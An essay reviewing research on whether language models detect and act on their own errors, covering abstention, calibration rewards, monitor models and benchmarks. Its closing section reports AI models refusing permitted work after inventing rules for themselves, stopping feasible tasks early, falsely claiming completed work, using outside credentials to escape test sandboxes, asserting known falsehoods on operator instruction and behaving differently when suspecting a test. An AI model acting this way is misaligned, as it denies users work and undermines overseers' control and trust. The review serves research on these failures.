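If someone asks a model how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't mention the dog's weight, the model should ask for the weight or point out that it is missing. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some questions lacked necessary information, while others rested on a false premise, concerned events after the model's training, or had no known answer. The researchers made some of the mathematics and science questions by deleting everything except the final question from existing problems.

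The main score is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. A model that always abstained would score perfectly, but the researchers also checked precision and found that models rarely abstained when they shouldn't have. Another language model classified which responses counted as abstaining, and its labels matched human judgements on 88 percent of a sample.

Scale made almost no difference to how well models abstained. Average recall in Meta's Llama 3.1 family was about the same at 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. More accurate models were not reliably better at abstaining either. Accuracy and abstention rose together on school mathematics problems with missing information, but on questions about recent events the more accurate models abstained less.

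Reasoning training made models worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, with the models they were built from, and found that abstention fell by an average of 24 percent. It fell even in mathematics and science, the subjects that reasoning training concentrates on. Letting the models reason for longer made them more accurate on answerable questions but generally reduced abstention further. The models often invented the missing information, and sometimes gave a definite answer after expressing uncertainty in their reasoning.

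This last observation suggests that the drop isn't entirely a failure of monitoring. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly concludes that reasoning models internally register whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't. A model can therefore have a low abstention score and still know its limits fairly well.

The flat trend in Llama is also ambiguous because all three sizes had gone through post-training. Larger base models might have been better at recognising unanswerable questions, and post-training might have removed that advantage. Kirichenko and colleagues partly separated the effects of the training stages by testing Tülu 3, a series whose developers released a checkpoint after each stage of post-training. Overall, post-training made the 8-billion-parameter model abstain more often than its base model, except on questions with missing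 context. But the last stage reduced abstention. This stage was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the final answer and rewards the model if it is right.

This fits the argument about guessing, because "I don't know" gets no reward when every training problem has an answer that a program can check. But the result comes from one small model, and the earlier stages had the opposite effect. Post-training as a whole made the Tülu model abstain more often, so it does not simply remove the ability.

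### Rewards for accurate confidence

If rewards for right answers are the problem, developers could reward accurate confidence as well. Damani and colleagues (2025) do this in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. The model gives an answer and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1, and its reward is

$$R=c-(q-c)^2$$

where *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second term is the Brier score for that answer. Suppose the model has a 40 percent chance of being right. If it claims to be certain, it gets 1 when it is right and −1 when it is wrong, for an average of −0.2. If it admits to 40 percent, the average is 0.16. A reward for accuracy alone would give 0.4 in both cases.

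A model with a probability *p* of being right does best by setting *q* equal to *p*, which gives an average reward of *p*². Because this grows with *p*, the model should also choose the answer that is most likely to be right. With the Brier term alone, a model could avoid all penalties by giving an absurd answer with zero confidence, but here that strategy earns 0, which is less than *p*² whenever the model has some chance of being right.

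The reward also encourages sensitivity, which a reward based on average calibration wouldn't. Suppose a model gets 60 percent of its answers right and always states 60 percent confidence. Its calibration error is zero and its average reward is 0.36. A model with the same accuracy that stated 100 percent confidence in every right answer and 0 percent in every wrong one would average 0.60.

Damani and colleagues report that this reward improved calibration without reducing accuracy, on both the training tasks and others, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse. If the result holds for much larger models, developers can preserve this part of self-monitoring without giving up much. The result is also evidence against the idea that insufficient scale is the obstacle, because the improvement needed no extra parameters.

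Liu and colleagues describe related work that added metacognitive accuracy as a second training signal in reinforcement learning. This consistently improved "faithful calibration", the agreement between a model's expressed confidence and its internal uncertainty, in a range of models. That internal uncertainty needn't match the model's accuracy. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time and says it is certain is perfectly faithful. Training for faithfulness can therefore fix how a model reports uncertainty without helping it detect errors. Liu and colleagues also cite work by Chen and colleagues in which training a model to verify its own answers improved its reasoning, so monitoring and performance don't always compete.

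Transfer to new domains is a harder test. Kadavath and colleagues trained a model to predict whether it knew the answers to trivia questions, but its predictions were much less informative when the task was completing stories. A reward can teach a model which topics it tends to get wrong, but this helps only when those topics recur. To show that training had improved monitoring in general, researchers would need to find higher AUC on unfamiliar kinds of task. Better calibration on those tasks would not be enough, because the model could simply have become less confident about everything.

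### A separate model as monitor

*Meta-R1* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2025) instead leaves the reasoning model unchanged and adds a small second model to supervise it, following the two levels described by Nelson and Narens. The small model first identifies what is known and what must be found, rates the problem as easy, medium or hard, and chooses a strategy and a limit on the number of steps.

While the large model reasons, a program counts two kinds of words in each stretch of text: those used in derivations, such as "assume", and those that mark a change of strategy, such as "wait" and "alternatively". If either kind becomes too frequent, or if too long has passed since the last check, the small model looks for errors. When it finds one, it writes advice, which the program inserts into the large model's chain of reasoning. If the large model exceeds its limit, the program makes it stop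 and answer.

Dong and colleagues tested the system on three mathematics benchmarks. With a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model and a 3-billion-parameter monitor, average accuracy rose from 84.0 to 87.0 percent, and the reasoning became about 31 percent shorter. With a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, accuracy rose from 87.4 to 89.5 percent. The paper's headline gain of 27.3 percent is the relative improvement over the weakest alternative on one benchmark, AIME 2024, where the system scored 70.0 and the alternative 55.0. The unaided 14-billion-parameter model scored 64.4 on that benchmark, which has only 30 problems, so supervision added fewer than two correct answers. Another method, DEER, also scored 70.0.

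These results are weak evidence about self-monitoring. Dong and colleagues measured accuracy and length, not how often the monitor was right when it reported an error. Removing the checking stage reduced accuracy by 1.4 points on school problems and 0.7 on harder ones, so the checks seem to help a little. But a second model detects the errors, and without it the first would be no better at judging its own answers.

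The size of the monitor made little difference. For the 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, increasing the monitor from 3 to 7 billion parameters brought no improvement, and a 14-billion-parameter monitor added 0.1 points. Useful monitoring may not require a large model, or most of the benefit may have come from the planning and the limit on steps, which don't depend on finding errors.

### Separating scale from rewards

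The evidence favours the explanation that rewards remove calibration. Small base models are calibrated, the theory explains why, and calibration got worse during post-training in two separate models. Scale isn't the main source of calibration, and a lack of scale doesn't explain why some models are missing it.

The effect on sensitivity is less certain. Instruction tuning barely changed it in the one clean comparison, while reasoning training raised it on trivia and apparently lowered it on digits. Post-training can also improve self-monitoring. In Lindsey's experiments with injected concepts, no base model gave more correct detections than false alarms. The best post-trained model did better, but it detected the injection in only about a fifth of trials. Ackerman found growing evidence of self-assessment in models released since early 2024, as developers relied more on post-training. We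 would expect the opposite if current rewards were steadily destroying the ability. The rewards more likely determine whether a model reports and acts on signs of its own errors than whether it can detect them.

To separate the explanations, researchers could take base models of four or five sizes from one family and train two copies of each with reinforcement learning on the same problems. One copy would be rewarded only for right answers, and the other would also be scored on its confidence. The researchers would measure AUC at matched accuracy before and after training, using both answer probabilities and stated confidence. The base models would need examples in the prompt to state their confidence.

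| Models | If scale does not supply sensitivity | If current rewards remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Base | AUC flat across sizes | AUC rises with size |
| Reward for right answers only | Still flat | Below the base models, with the largest fall in the biggest |
| Reward that also scores confidence | Higher than base by a similar amount at every size | At or above base, and still rising with size |

A third set of copies should learn long reasoning by imitation, with no reward. If their sensitivity fell as much as that of the models rewarded for right answers, the cause would be the long chains of reasoning rather than the reward. The tasks should include both factual questions and long calculations, because the effect of reasoning seems to differ between them.

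Part of this can be tested without new training, because the Tülu checkpoints already isolate supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning in a single pipeline. Kirichenko and colleagues have measured how abstention changes at each stage. Measuring AUC on the same checkpoints would show whether the last stage made the model worse at distinguishing its errors from its correct answers, or only less likely to abstain.

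## Whether models act on the errors they detect

A model's estimate that its answer is probably wrong is of little use if the model gives that answer anyway. In *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to rate their chance of success from 0 to 1 before and after attempting each problem. Higher ratings went with higher accuracy, so the models had some useful information about their own performance. But a model's ratings were not consistently related to how long it reasoned.

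Reasoning length is a crude measure of control, because it can be sensible to give up early on a hopeless problem and spend longer on a difficult but solvable one. Four other recent benchmarks instead measure decisions, such as whether to revise an opinion, withdraw an answer, ask for help or skip a problem.

### Revising an opinion under disagreement

In *MEDLEY-BENCH*, Abtahi, Karbalaie and colleagues (2026) make the strongest claim about scale. They report that larger models within a family are better at judging the quality of reasoning (evaluation) but no better at adjusting their own beliefs (control). They tested 35 models from 12 families on 130 cases in medical diagnosis, troubleshooting, code review, software architecture and statistics. A hundred of the cases deliberately have no single right answer.

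Each case has three steps. The model first assesses five claims and gives its confidence in each. It then gets its own answer back with a checklist for identifying its least certain claim, the best argument against its most certain one, and any contradictions. Finally, it sees answers from eight other models and a summary of which way the majority leans on each claim. Comparing the answers after each step separates the changes a model makes when reviewing its own work from those it makes after seeing what other models answered.

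The Medley Metacognition Score gives equal weight to reflective updating, social robustness and articulation. Fixed rules calculate reflective updating and most of social robustness from changes in a model's confidence. For example, a model scores higher if it changes its confidence most on the claims that the other models disagree about. Articulation depends mainly on language models that judge how well the model explains itself. The second overall score, the Medley Ability Score, averages four abilities, including evaluation and control, and comes entirely from the judges' ratings. The "control" in the headline claim is therefore a judge's opinion of how well a model justifies changing or keeping its position.

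Even on these ratings, the claim conflicts with the published scores. In the GPT series that Abtahi and colleagues highlight, evaluation rises from 46.3 to 67.5 and control from 62.1 to 82.3. In their Gemma series, both scores rise with each larger model up to 27 billion parameters, then fall in the 31-billion-parameter model. The overall scores of the five Gemma models (30, 50, 60, 61 and 57) are poor evidence about the effect of size, because the models span several versions (Gemma 2, 3, 3n and 4).

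Comparing models of the same generation avoids this problem. The table shows how much each score changed from the smaller model to the larger one. (Anthropic doesn't publish its models' sizes, but Abtahi and colleagues treat Haiku as the smaller.)

| Models | Evaluation | Control | Reflective updating | Social robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Nano to full | +19.7 | +10.7 | +3.0 | −1.5 |
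| GPT-5.4, Mini to full | +0.7 | +1.3 | −0.8 | +0.6 |
| GPT-OSS, 20B to 120B | +14.9 | +24.9 | +1.8 | +4.4 |
| Gemma 3, 12B to 27B | +3.2 | +4.1 | −0.8 | +1.9 |
| Qwen 3, 8B to 32B | +6.6 | +2.4 | +1.5 | −0.7 |
| Qwen 3.5, 27B to 397B | +6.2 | +5.9 | +2.1 | +0.5 |
| Llama 4, Scout to Maverick | +7.2 | +13.4 | −1.2 | +1.6 |
| Claude 4.5, Haiku to Sonnet | −8.6 | −7.9 | −0.9 | −0.8 |

Evaluation and control scores move in the same direction in every pair, with similar average gains of 6.2 and 6.9 points. The two mostly rule-based scores rise by less than a point on average. Larger models therefore usually explain their revisions better, but there is little sign that they revise better. This conclusion is easier to defend than the claim that control doesn't scale, but it is still uncertain because the rule-based scores differ little among any of the models and may be too coarse to show an improvement.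 In cases without a right answer, the proper amount of revision also depends partly on the designers' judgement.

Abtahi and colleagues also report that evaluation is the weakest ability in all 35 models, relative to each model's own average, and they interpret this as a gap between knowing and doing. These relative scores sum to about zero, so every model must have a weakest ability. It could be evaluation in most of them only because the judges mark evaluation more strictly. Both Claude models are also exceptions, because they score lower on self-regulation than on evaluation. And if evaluation is weaker than control, the models are worse at knowing than at doing, which is the opposite of the usual knowing–doing gap.

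A follow-up with 11 models tests behaviour more directly. It reversed the figures for how strongly the other models agreed but left their arguments unchanged. This should have little effect on a model that weighs arguments. The reversal changed Qwen3-8B's score by 7.3 points and Qwen3-32B's by only 0.6, as one would expect if the larger model had better control. The Claude models showed the opposite pattern, with a change of 0.2 points for Haiku and 4.3 for the larger Sonnet.

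### Withdrawing answers and asking for help

Cacioli's Metacognitive Monitoring Battery covers six domains: learning, metacognition, social cognition, attention, executive function and deciding in advance whether to seek help. Its measure of selective withdrawal had no consistent relation to model size and little relation to accuracy. Cacioli describes the accuracy and withdrawal rankings as "largely inverted", but the two scores have a weak positive correlation of 0.16 across models.

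Monitoring and control can be badly connected, as in DeepSeek-R1, which withdrew 91 to 99 percent of its answers on the first five tasks even though all its answers on four of those tasks were right. By contrast, five models kept nearly every answer. Cacioli considers this consistent with monitoring that doesn't lead to control, but a model that couldn't tell which answers were wrong would behave the same way. On six trick questions in the learning task, 17 of the 20 models got every answer wrong, kept every answer and bet on every answer. The simplest explanation is that they didn't detect the errors.

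In the help-seeking task, a model chooses whether to answer alone, ask for a hint or decline. A right answer gets full credit without a hint and half credit with one, while declining gets a quarter. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the best of the 20 models at withdrawing its wrong answers, yet it answered 98.6 percent of these questions without a hint. Cacioli concludes that it monitors but does not regulate. However, even if a hint guaranteed a right answer, a model should ask for one only if it has less than a 50 percent chance of being right alone. Judging by its score, Sonnet got only about six of the 72 questions wrong, so it had little to gain from asking.

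*MetaLoop* (Petrova, Burden and Wynne) tested 12 models and 460 people on seven tasks. The benchmark, published by Prolific, a company that recruits research participants, covers the full sequence of judging uncertainty, acting on it and learning from feedback. Most of the models gave usable confidence ratings but did not act suitably on them, and only one combined good calibration with rational betting. People also failed to act well on their judgements, but because they were too afraid of losses, whereas the models were overconfident. People had a clear advantage only in noticing when a question needed clarification.

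Petrova and colleagues report that accuracy did not predict metacognitive ability and that highly accurate models routinely approved their own errors. The study covered only twelve models, too few to rule out a fairly strong relation, and accuracy is an imperfect indicator of model size.

### Choosing which problems to attempt

*TRIAGE* (Al Nazi and Dipta, 2026) gave models a task similar to a timed exam. It first recorded whether each model solved each problem and how many tokens the model used. It then showed the model a set of about 30 problems, with a budget of half the tokens the model had needed for the whole set. Before seeing any results, the model had to choose which problems to attempt, in what order, and how many tokens to spend on each.

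The score compares the number of problems solved under the plan, *V*, with the results of a random order and of a perfect plan:

$$\eta=\frac{V-V_{\text{random}}}{V_{\text{perfect}}-V_{\text{random}}}$$

For example, suppose a model can solve problem A with 2,000 tokens and B with 3,000, but would spend 5,000 on C and fail. Its budget is 5,000 tokens, half of what it would spend on all three. The perfect plan solves A and B. A random plan solves one problem on average across the six orders. A model that starts with C solves nothing and scores −1, while one that attempts A and then B scores 1.

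Al Nazi and Dipta scored every plan in two ways. In the first, the token allocations were advisory, and each problem used as many tokens as it had originally needed. In the second, the allocations were binding. If the model in the example gave 1,500 tokens to A and 3,500 to B, it would get no credit for A, and its score would fall from 1 to 0.

Across 20 models in 30 configurations and four sets of problems, the average score was 0.10 when allocations were advisory, only slightly better than chance, and −0.60 when they were binding. The binding score makes the models' planning look worse than it was, because the random plans used for comparison did not have binding allocations. The scoring also assumes that a model would need as many tokens under a tight limit as it had used without one.

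Most of the loss came from misjudging how much work each problem would take. Al Nazi and Dipta kept each plan's choice and order of problems but allotted every problem 20 percent more than it was recorded as needing, within the same budget. This recovered 89 percent of the difference between the two scores. Dividing the budget equally recovered 57 percent, so the models would have done better without estimating each problem individually. TRIAGE tests control, but this failure is largely one of self-knowledge, since the models did not know how much work they would need.

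Extended reasoning generally raised accuracy but had mixed effects on the planning score. It did help ten models tested with and without it to recognize which questions to skip, raising the share of unanswerable questions they left out of their plans from 0.26 to 0.47. Kirichenko and colleagues, whose questions Al Nazi and Dipta reused, had found that reasoning training made models less likely to abstain. The results may differ because one study varied the use of extended reasoning and the other varied training. It may also be easier for a model to skip a question when planning than to stop after starting to answer it.

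### Correcting answers with and without outside feedback

Self-correction is the most familiar form of control. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang et al., 2023) found that models' accuracy on reasoning problems tended to fall when they reviewed their answers without outside feedback. Some earlier reports of success had used the correct answers to decide when a model should stop revising, which gave the model information it would not normally have.

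Suppose that a model has accuracy *a*, and that a round of revision repairs a share *r* of its wrong answers and spoils a share *s* of its right ones. Its new accuracy is

$$a'=a(1-s)+(1-a)r$$

Revision raises accuracy only if a model repairs more answers than it spoils. If *s* is 2 percent, a model with 50 percent accuracy spoils one of its 50 correct answers in every 100 questions, so it breaks even by repairing one of its 50 errors. A model with 95 percent accuracy spoils about two correct answers and has to repair two of its five errors. More accurate models have to revise more selectively to gain anything, so a larger model could lose more from self-correction than a smaller one even if its control were just as good.

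Current models can improve their answers without outside feedback, at least on hard problems. Cao and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 1,859 difficult questions in science, programming and visual reasoning. It got 48.3 percent right on the first attempt, and 52.4 percent after criticising its answers and revising those that seemed wrong. At least one of its attempts was right on 56.6 percent of the questions, so on about 4 percent of all questions it gave a right answer at some point but finished with a wrong one.

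Prompts to reconsider can also make models revise too much. In a test by Abtahi and colleagues, five models revised 37 percent of their claims after a general request to review them, and 96 percent after receiving a checklist. A model that revises nearly every claim isn't using its uncertainty to choose which ones to revise.

Outside feedback gives a model better grounds for revision, but the model still has to seek it and use it. In *Thinking Before Thinking*, Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026) used a programming benchmark in which a model rebuilds a program it can run but whose code it can't read. The model can compare its version's output with the original's as often as its budget allows. With an ordinary control loop, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed about 64 percent of the hidden tests, whether it was allowed 400 or 1,200 model calls. It stopped after using only about 18 percent of the larger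 allowance, although more feedback was available.

Models may also fail to apply feedback to new questions. In one experiment in *MIRROR* (Wang, 2026), models received feedback on their answers in one subject, then bet on new answers in that subject and an unrelated one. If they had learned something about their own reliability, their bets should have differed between the two subjects. For most of the 15 models, the difference was close to zero.

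### Control supplied from outside the model

If a model doesn't act on its own uncertainty, the software around it can. Wang tested this on 16 models with 597 tasks, each with two parts requiring different skills. Models could proceed alone, use a tool or pass the problem on. Wang first measured each model's accuracy in eight subjects and classed the subjects below that model's median as weak. The confident failure rate is the share of parts in weak subjects that a model attempted alone and got wrong.

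| Condition | Confident failure rate |
|---|---|
| No information about its own accuracy | 0.600 |
| Model sees its own scores | 0.605 |
| Model sees its scores and instructions on how to use them | 0.514 |
| Software uses the scores to decide what to pass on | 0.143 |

The first two rows are the most informative. Giving the models accurate information about their own weaknesses made no measurable difference to their failures. Instructions then produced a moderate, statistically significant improvement. Wang claims in the abstract that only external constraint works, which overlooks this result.

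The rate of confident failures in the last row is low partly by definition. A model can't fail confidently on a problem that the software has handed off, and software that handed off every problem would have a rate of zero. The model would not have failed on 38.7 percent of the tasks that Wang's software handed off. The overall success rate is a fairer measure. It rose from 0.373 to 0.475 when whoever received the problems solved about half of them, a much smaller benefit than the reduction in confident failures suggests.

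Model size had no consistent effect on the confident failure rate. Without any help, the rate was 0.787 in Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, 0.550 with 70 billion and 0.613 with 405 billion. In Gemma 3, it rose from 0.515 with 12 billion parameters to 0.688 with 27 billion. These rates combine a model's accuracy with its decisions, so they don't measure control on its own.

Cao and colleagues used the model's own ratings instead of measured scores. They had Sonnet 4.6 rate its confidence on 100 separate problems, then fitted a simple rule that uses the two ratings to predict whether an answer is right. When the rule rejects an answer, the software prompts the model to try again. The model sees its earlier answers and its reasons for doubting them, but not its earlier reasoning, because that might lead it to repeat the mistake. If there are several attempts, a separate call to the model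 picks one.

This raised accuracy from 48.3 to 56.9 percent, with an average of 2.4 attempts per question. Acting on doubts accounted for only part of the gain, since making four attempts at every question and choosing among them without ratings reached 53.7 percent. That method cost nearly twice as much per question, though, so the ratings did help the software decide where another attempt was worthwhile.

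In the Meta-Reasoning Agent of Dahal and colleagues, the same model does the work and supervises it, in separate calls. After each round of work, a controller assesses what the agent has learned, proposes next steps, weighs them against the remaining budget, and instructs the workers. The controller keeps a short summary of progress and can look up earlier results. Dahal and colleagues compared this design with an agent that had the same workers but chose each step in a single call that included the full history.

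The staged controller scored higher in all 12 combinations of three models and four benchmarks, by an average of 3.6 to 4.2 points per benchmark. On the program-rebuilding test, it raised GPT-5.5's score from 63.7 to 71.5 percent. With a budget of 400 calls on the same test, however, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 56.6 percent under staged control and 62.7 percent under the simpler controller. Staged control also did worse on chess problems, apparently because further checking led models to change correct answers. Dahal and colleagues did not test the parts of the design separately, so it isn't clear whether the stages, the summary or the access to earlier work produced the gains.

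### Where the deficit lies

Some of the deficit is clearly in control. Wang's models did not use scores that described their own weaknesses, and Cao and colleagues got better answers from an unchanged model by applying a rule that used only the model's own ratings. Useful information was available in both cases, but the models made little use of it by default. Rewards that favour guessing could explain this.

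But the same studies found limits in monitoring. Cao and colleagues found that a model's ratings helped predict which questions it would get wrong, but did not reliably identify the best of several attempts at the same question, so they hid the ratings from the model call that made the final choice. Models may be better at recognising a difficult question than a bad answer to it.

How well a model monitors its work also depends on how it is prompted. When Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote mathematical proofs for Dahal and colleagues, the confidence it gave at the end of each attempt had an AUC of 0.55, barely better than guessing. When it acted as controller, in separate calls, its verdicts had an AUC of 0.88. The model could recognise many of its errors when judging the work was a separate task. Someone who saw only the first figure would have blamed a lack of monitoring ability and might have expected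 a larger model to fix it.

Developers can therefore improve control a good deal without adding parameters. The effect of adding them is much less certain. The judges' ratings in MEDLEY-BENCH rise with model size, its rule-based scores hardly change, and the withdrawal and confident-failure results differ between model families. None of these comparisons holds the quality of monitoring constant, so they can't show whether a larger model acts better on the errors it detects or just detects errors more accurately.

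External control also depends on the signals it receives. Software that retries only the answers a model doubts would not have retried any of the 17 models' wrong answers to Cacioli's trick questions, because the models bet on every one of them.

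## What a rising general score permits one to expect of self-monitoring

If models' general scores keep rising, it is natural to expect that models will soon be able to check their own work. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. General capability, as standard tests measure it, will keep rising.
2. Whatever raises it also makes models better at detecting their own errors.
3. Detection will improve enough to keep up with the tasks that people give to models.
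4. A model that detects an error will repair it, report it or stop.

Both sides of the dispute over scaling accept that scores will rise. Supporters of one general ability also need the claim that the gains extend to error detection (premise 2). This follows if monitoring belongs to the general factor, but they haven't shown that it does. Supporters of uneven growth reject the claim, or accept it only for functions that training exercises. Li and colleagues go furthest and think meta-monitoring gets worse as most other functions improve.

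Researchers who found better self-monitoring in larger models have the most direct evidence that detection improves, but they can still doubt that it will keep up with the work people assign (premise 3). No matter how good detection becomes, the results of Cao and colleagues and of Wang count against the assumption that models act on what they detect (premise 4).

The claim that detection improves with general capability is also broader than any claim about scaling, because post-training and longer reasoning raise scores too. Evidence that a larger base model monitors itself better doesn't show that a later model of the same size, trained with a different reward, will do so.

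### Fewer errors on longer tasks

Models can improve and still fall behind the work they receive. Suppose that a task has *n* steps, that a model makes an error in a share *e* of them, and that it catches and repairs a share *d* of its errors. If the steps are independent and a single remaining error spoils the task, the probability of success is

$$P=\bigl[1-e(1-d)\bigr]^{n}$$

A model that makes an error in 2 percent of steps and catches half its errors leaves 1 percent of steps wrong, so it succeeds on a 20-step task 82 percent of the time. A newer model makes half as many errors per step but still catches only half of them. Because it is more capable, people give it 80-step tasks, and it succeeds on those 67 percent of the time.

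| | Steps | Errors per step | Share caught | Success | Missed errors per 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 20 | 2% | 50% | 82% | 20 |
| Newer model, same task | 20 | 1% | 50% | 90% | 10 |
| Newer model, task twice as long | 40 | 1% | 50% | 82% | 20 |
| Newer model, task four times as long | 80 | 1% | 50% | 67% | 40 |
| The same, with better detection | 80 | 1% | 75% | 82% | 20 |

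Since the models repair every error they catch, every failure in the table is one that the model missed. The newer model would hand over all its long tasks as finished, and a third of them would be wrong.

The second row shows the optimists' best counterargument. When task length is fixed, greater accuracy halves the number of missed errors even if detection doesn't improve, so people who give models the same work every year get more reliable results. Success falls only if tasks grow faster than the error rate shrinks. In this example, the two effects cancel out at 40 steps. At 80 steps, the newer model would have to catch three quarters of its errors to do as well as the older one did on short tasks.

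Some users do assign longer tasks. In Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026), a software developer describes leaving Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to work unattended overnight for more than 18 hours. In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz expects this to happen generally. A more capable model will probably get more complex and important work with less supervision, so its failures could do more damage even if they are rarer.

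Detection may improve, though. In the same Help Net Security article, an executive at Deloitte Consulting says that Opus 5.5 caught 72 percent of known bugs in code reviews, up from 56 percent for Opus 5. These figures come from a customer's testimonial, and reviewing code is different from catching one's own mistakes. But if a model's detection of its own errors improved by that much, success on the 80-step task would rise from 70 to 80 percent.

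Real steps are not independent either. A later step can expose an earlier error, as when a program won't run, which makes long tasks safer than the formula implies. But a model that misreads its instructions at the start may get every later step wrong for the same reason, and it is unlikely to detect the mistake later. The formula also leaves out false alarms, in which a model flags correct work as wrong and spoils it by changing it.

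### What an index leaves out

Some forecasts extrapolate the length of task that the best models can complete half the time. By the formula above, that length is about 69 steps for the older model and 138 for the newer one. It doubled because the newer model makes fewer errors, but it would also have doubled if the older model had kept making errors at the same rate and caught three quarters of them instead of half. One therefore can't tell from the trend whether detection has improved. The trend is also a poor guide to unsupervised work, which usually requires a success rate of more than 50 percent. If the required rate is 99 percent, the older model can manage a task of one step and the newer model a task of two.

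A single index, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, has a similar gap, because it summarises how many problems a model gets right and not how the model describes its failures. Two models that each complete 90 tasks in 100 would have the same index number even if the first admitted nine of its ten failures and the second admitted only five. A company that tolerates one unannounced failure in 100 tasks could leave the first model unsupervised. The second would have to complete 98 tasks in 100 to meet that standard if it still admitted only half its failures.

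The delay could be long. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz estimates that a gain of five points on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index roughly doubles a model's chance of success at a given task. He presumably means the odds, since a chance above 50 percent can't double. Going from 90 to 98 percent raises the odds from 9 to 49, which is nearly two and a half doublings, or about 12 points. He puts the latest gain in Anthropic's most capable line of models, from Mythos 5.1 to Mythos 5.2, at a little less than five points. The company could therefore still be checking every task after two more releases with gains of that size.

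Mythos 5.2 shows how a rising index can coexist with a persistent weakness. In the passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic reports that a steeper trend now describes its index better than the one-time jump it had reported before. Anthropic also had teams use the model on difficult scientific problems, and graders estimated that reproducing the results without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Yet Anthropic judged Mythos 5.2 "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty", since it overestimated how new a minor variation on existing work was. Earlier models had similar failures of judgement. This finding is qualitative, so it could conceal a slow improvement, but nobody could have inferred the weakness from the index.

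Such gaps are hard to avoid. METR, which evaluates AI models, called Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above its predecessor on "verifiable tasks", those with a result that someone can check. Benchmarks consist mostly of these tasks because researchers have to be able to mark the answers, and a model's judgement of its own ideas is much harder to mark. To predict how models will perform unsupervised, a forecaster therefore needs to track a second measure alongside the index, such as the share of its own failures that each new model reports on tasks as long as those people assign.

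### What developers report about models from 2026

Developers publish some evidence of this kind in system cards, which describe a new model's tests and risks. Anthropic gives the most detail. Mowshowitz, in *GPT 5.5*, calls OpenAI's card for that model "stingy" by comparison. Anthropic's most capable model comes in two versions with the same parameters. Fable is for general use, while Mythos has looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity and is available only to approved users.

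The trend in false claims of completed work is encouraging. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.8* describes that model as considerably more honest than its predecessor, especially on long tasks with tools. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5.1 & Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) reports that, in an automated audit using simulated scenarios, Mythos 5.1 was less likely than previous models to claim falsely that it had completed a task, or to invent inputs it had not received. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5, which followed three weeks later, had the best overall audit scores so far. Anthropic had also added impossible tasks to its tests, on which the only good outcome is for the model to admit that it can't succeed.

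Mynavi News' *Anthropic「Claude Opus 5.5」発表、Fable 5.1並みの性能 運用コストはOpus 5比40%減* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 tried to cross the limits set for it about 85 percent less often than Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1. The remaining attempts were minor, and the model reported them itself.

Staying within limits is different from noticing errors. A model may break out of a closed test environment deliberately, and a model that respects every limit may still give a wrong answer without detecting the error. Reporting its own breaches is closer to self-monitoring, but a model can notice a deliberate action more easily than a mistake.

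Anthropic reports that on factual questions without access to sources, Mythos 5.1 declined to answer less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was slightly lower, though within the margin of error. If that score is right answers minus wrong ones, the additional answers were wrong about as often as they were right. One would not expect this if a more capable model had a better sense of where its knowledge ends. Anthropic also found Mythos 5.1 less honest under pressure. When an operator instructed it to assert something it knew to be false, it complied more often than other recent models if it thought the harm was small. The fault in those cases is in what the model reports, since it had already recognized that the statement was false.

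Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, sometimes stopped working too early. *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, gives figures from the model's system card. In repeated programming tests, Mythos 5.2 left feasible work unfinished in 6 to 13 percent of medium and hard sessions, compared with 4 percent for Fable 5.1. On open-ended research problems of medium difficulty, it stopped without running an experiment in 63 percent of sessions. Yet Anthropic told METR that the model solved a clear majority of research tasks that each represented about a month of academic work.

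Mythos 5.2 is also much better at staying within limits than Mythos 5 and 5.1. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports results from more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened test environment. A model could solve most of these scenarios only by breaking out. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside in 39 percent of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21 percent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 percent.

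A greater readiness to stop could explain both changes. Stopping is right when a model can complete a task only by breaking the rules, but wrong when it could finish the task properly. If so, training made the model quicker to give up without making it much better at telling the two kinds of task apart. In the theory behind *d*′, this would be a shift in criterion with no gain in sensitivity. Edwin Arbus, a representative of Anthropic, gave a similar explanation for users' complaints about unfinished work. He said that during long sessions Claude sometimes makes up rules for itself and follows them so strictly that it refuses to do things it is allowed to do. Later tests showed that different instructions and supporting software could reduce the premature stops, so they don't reflect a fixed limit on the model's ability.

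More checking doesn't guarantee better monitoring. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5* lists limitations from the model's card, including unproductive checks of its own work and poor judgement of how much a task requires, which led the model to build more than necessary.

We can't isolate the effect of general capability from these reports, because Anthropic changes its post-training with every release. Opus 4.8, for example, lost some resistance to malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads. Mowshowitz thinks this was probably because Anthropic had removed some training to avoid dishonesty. The tests may also make the newest models look better than they are. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model that they were being tested, which makes it harder to predict their behaviour in ordinary use. A count of false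 claims also doesn't distinguish a model that missed its error from one that noticed the error but didn't report it.

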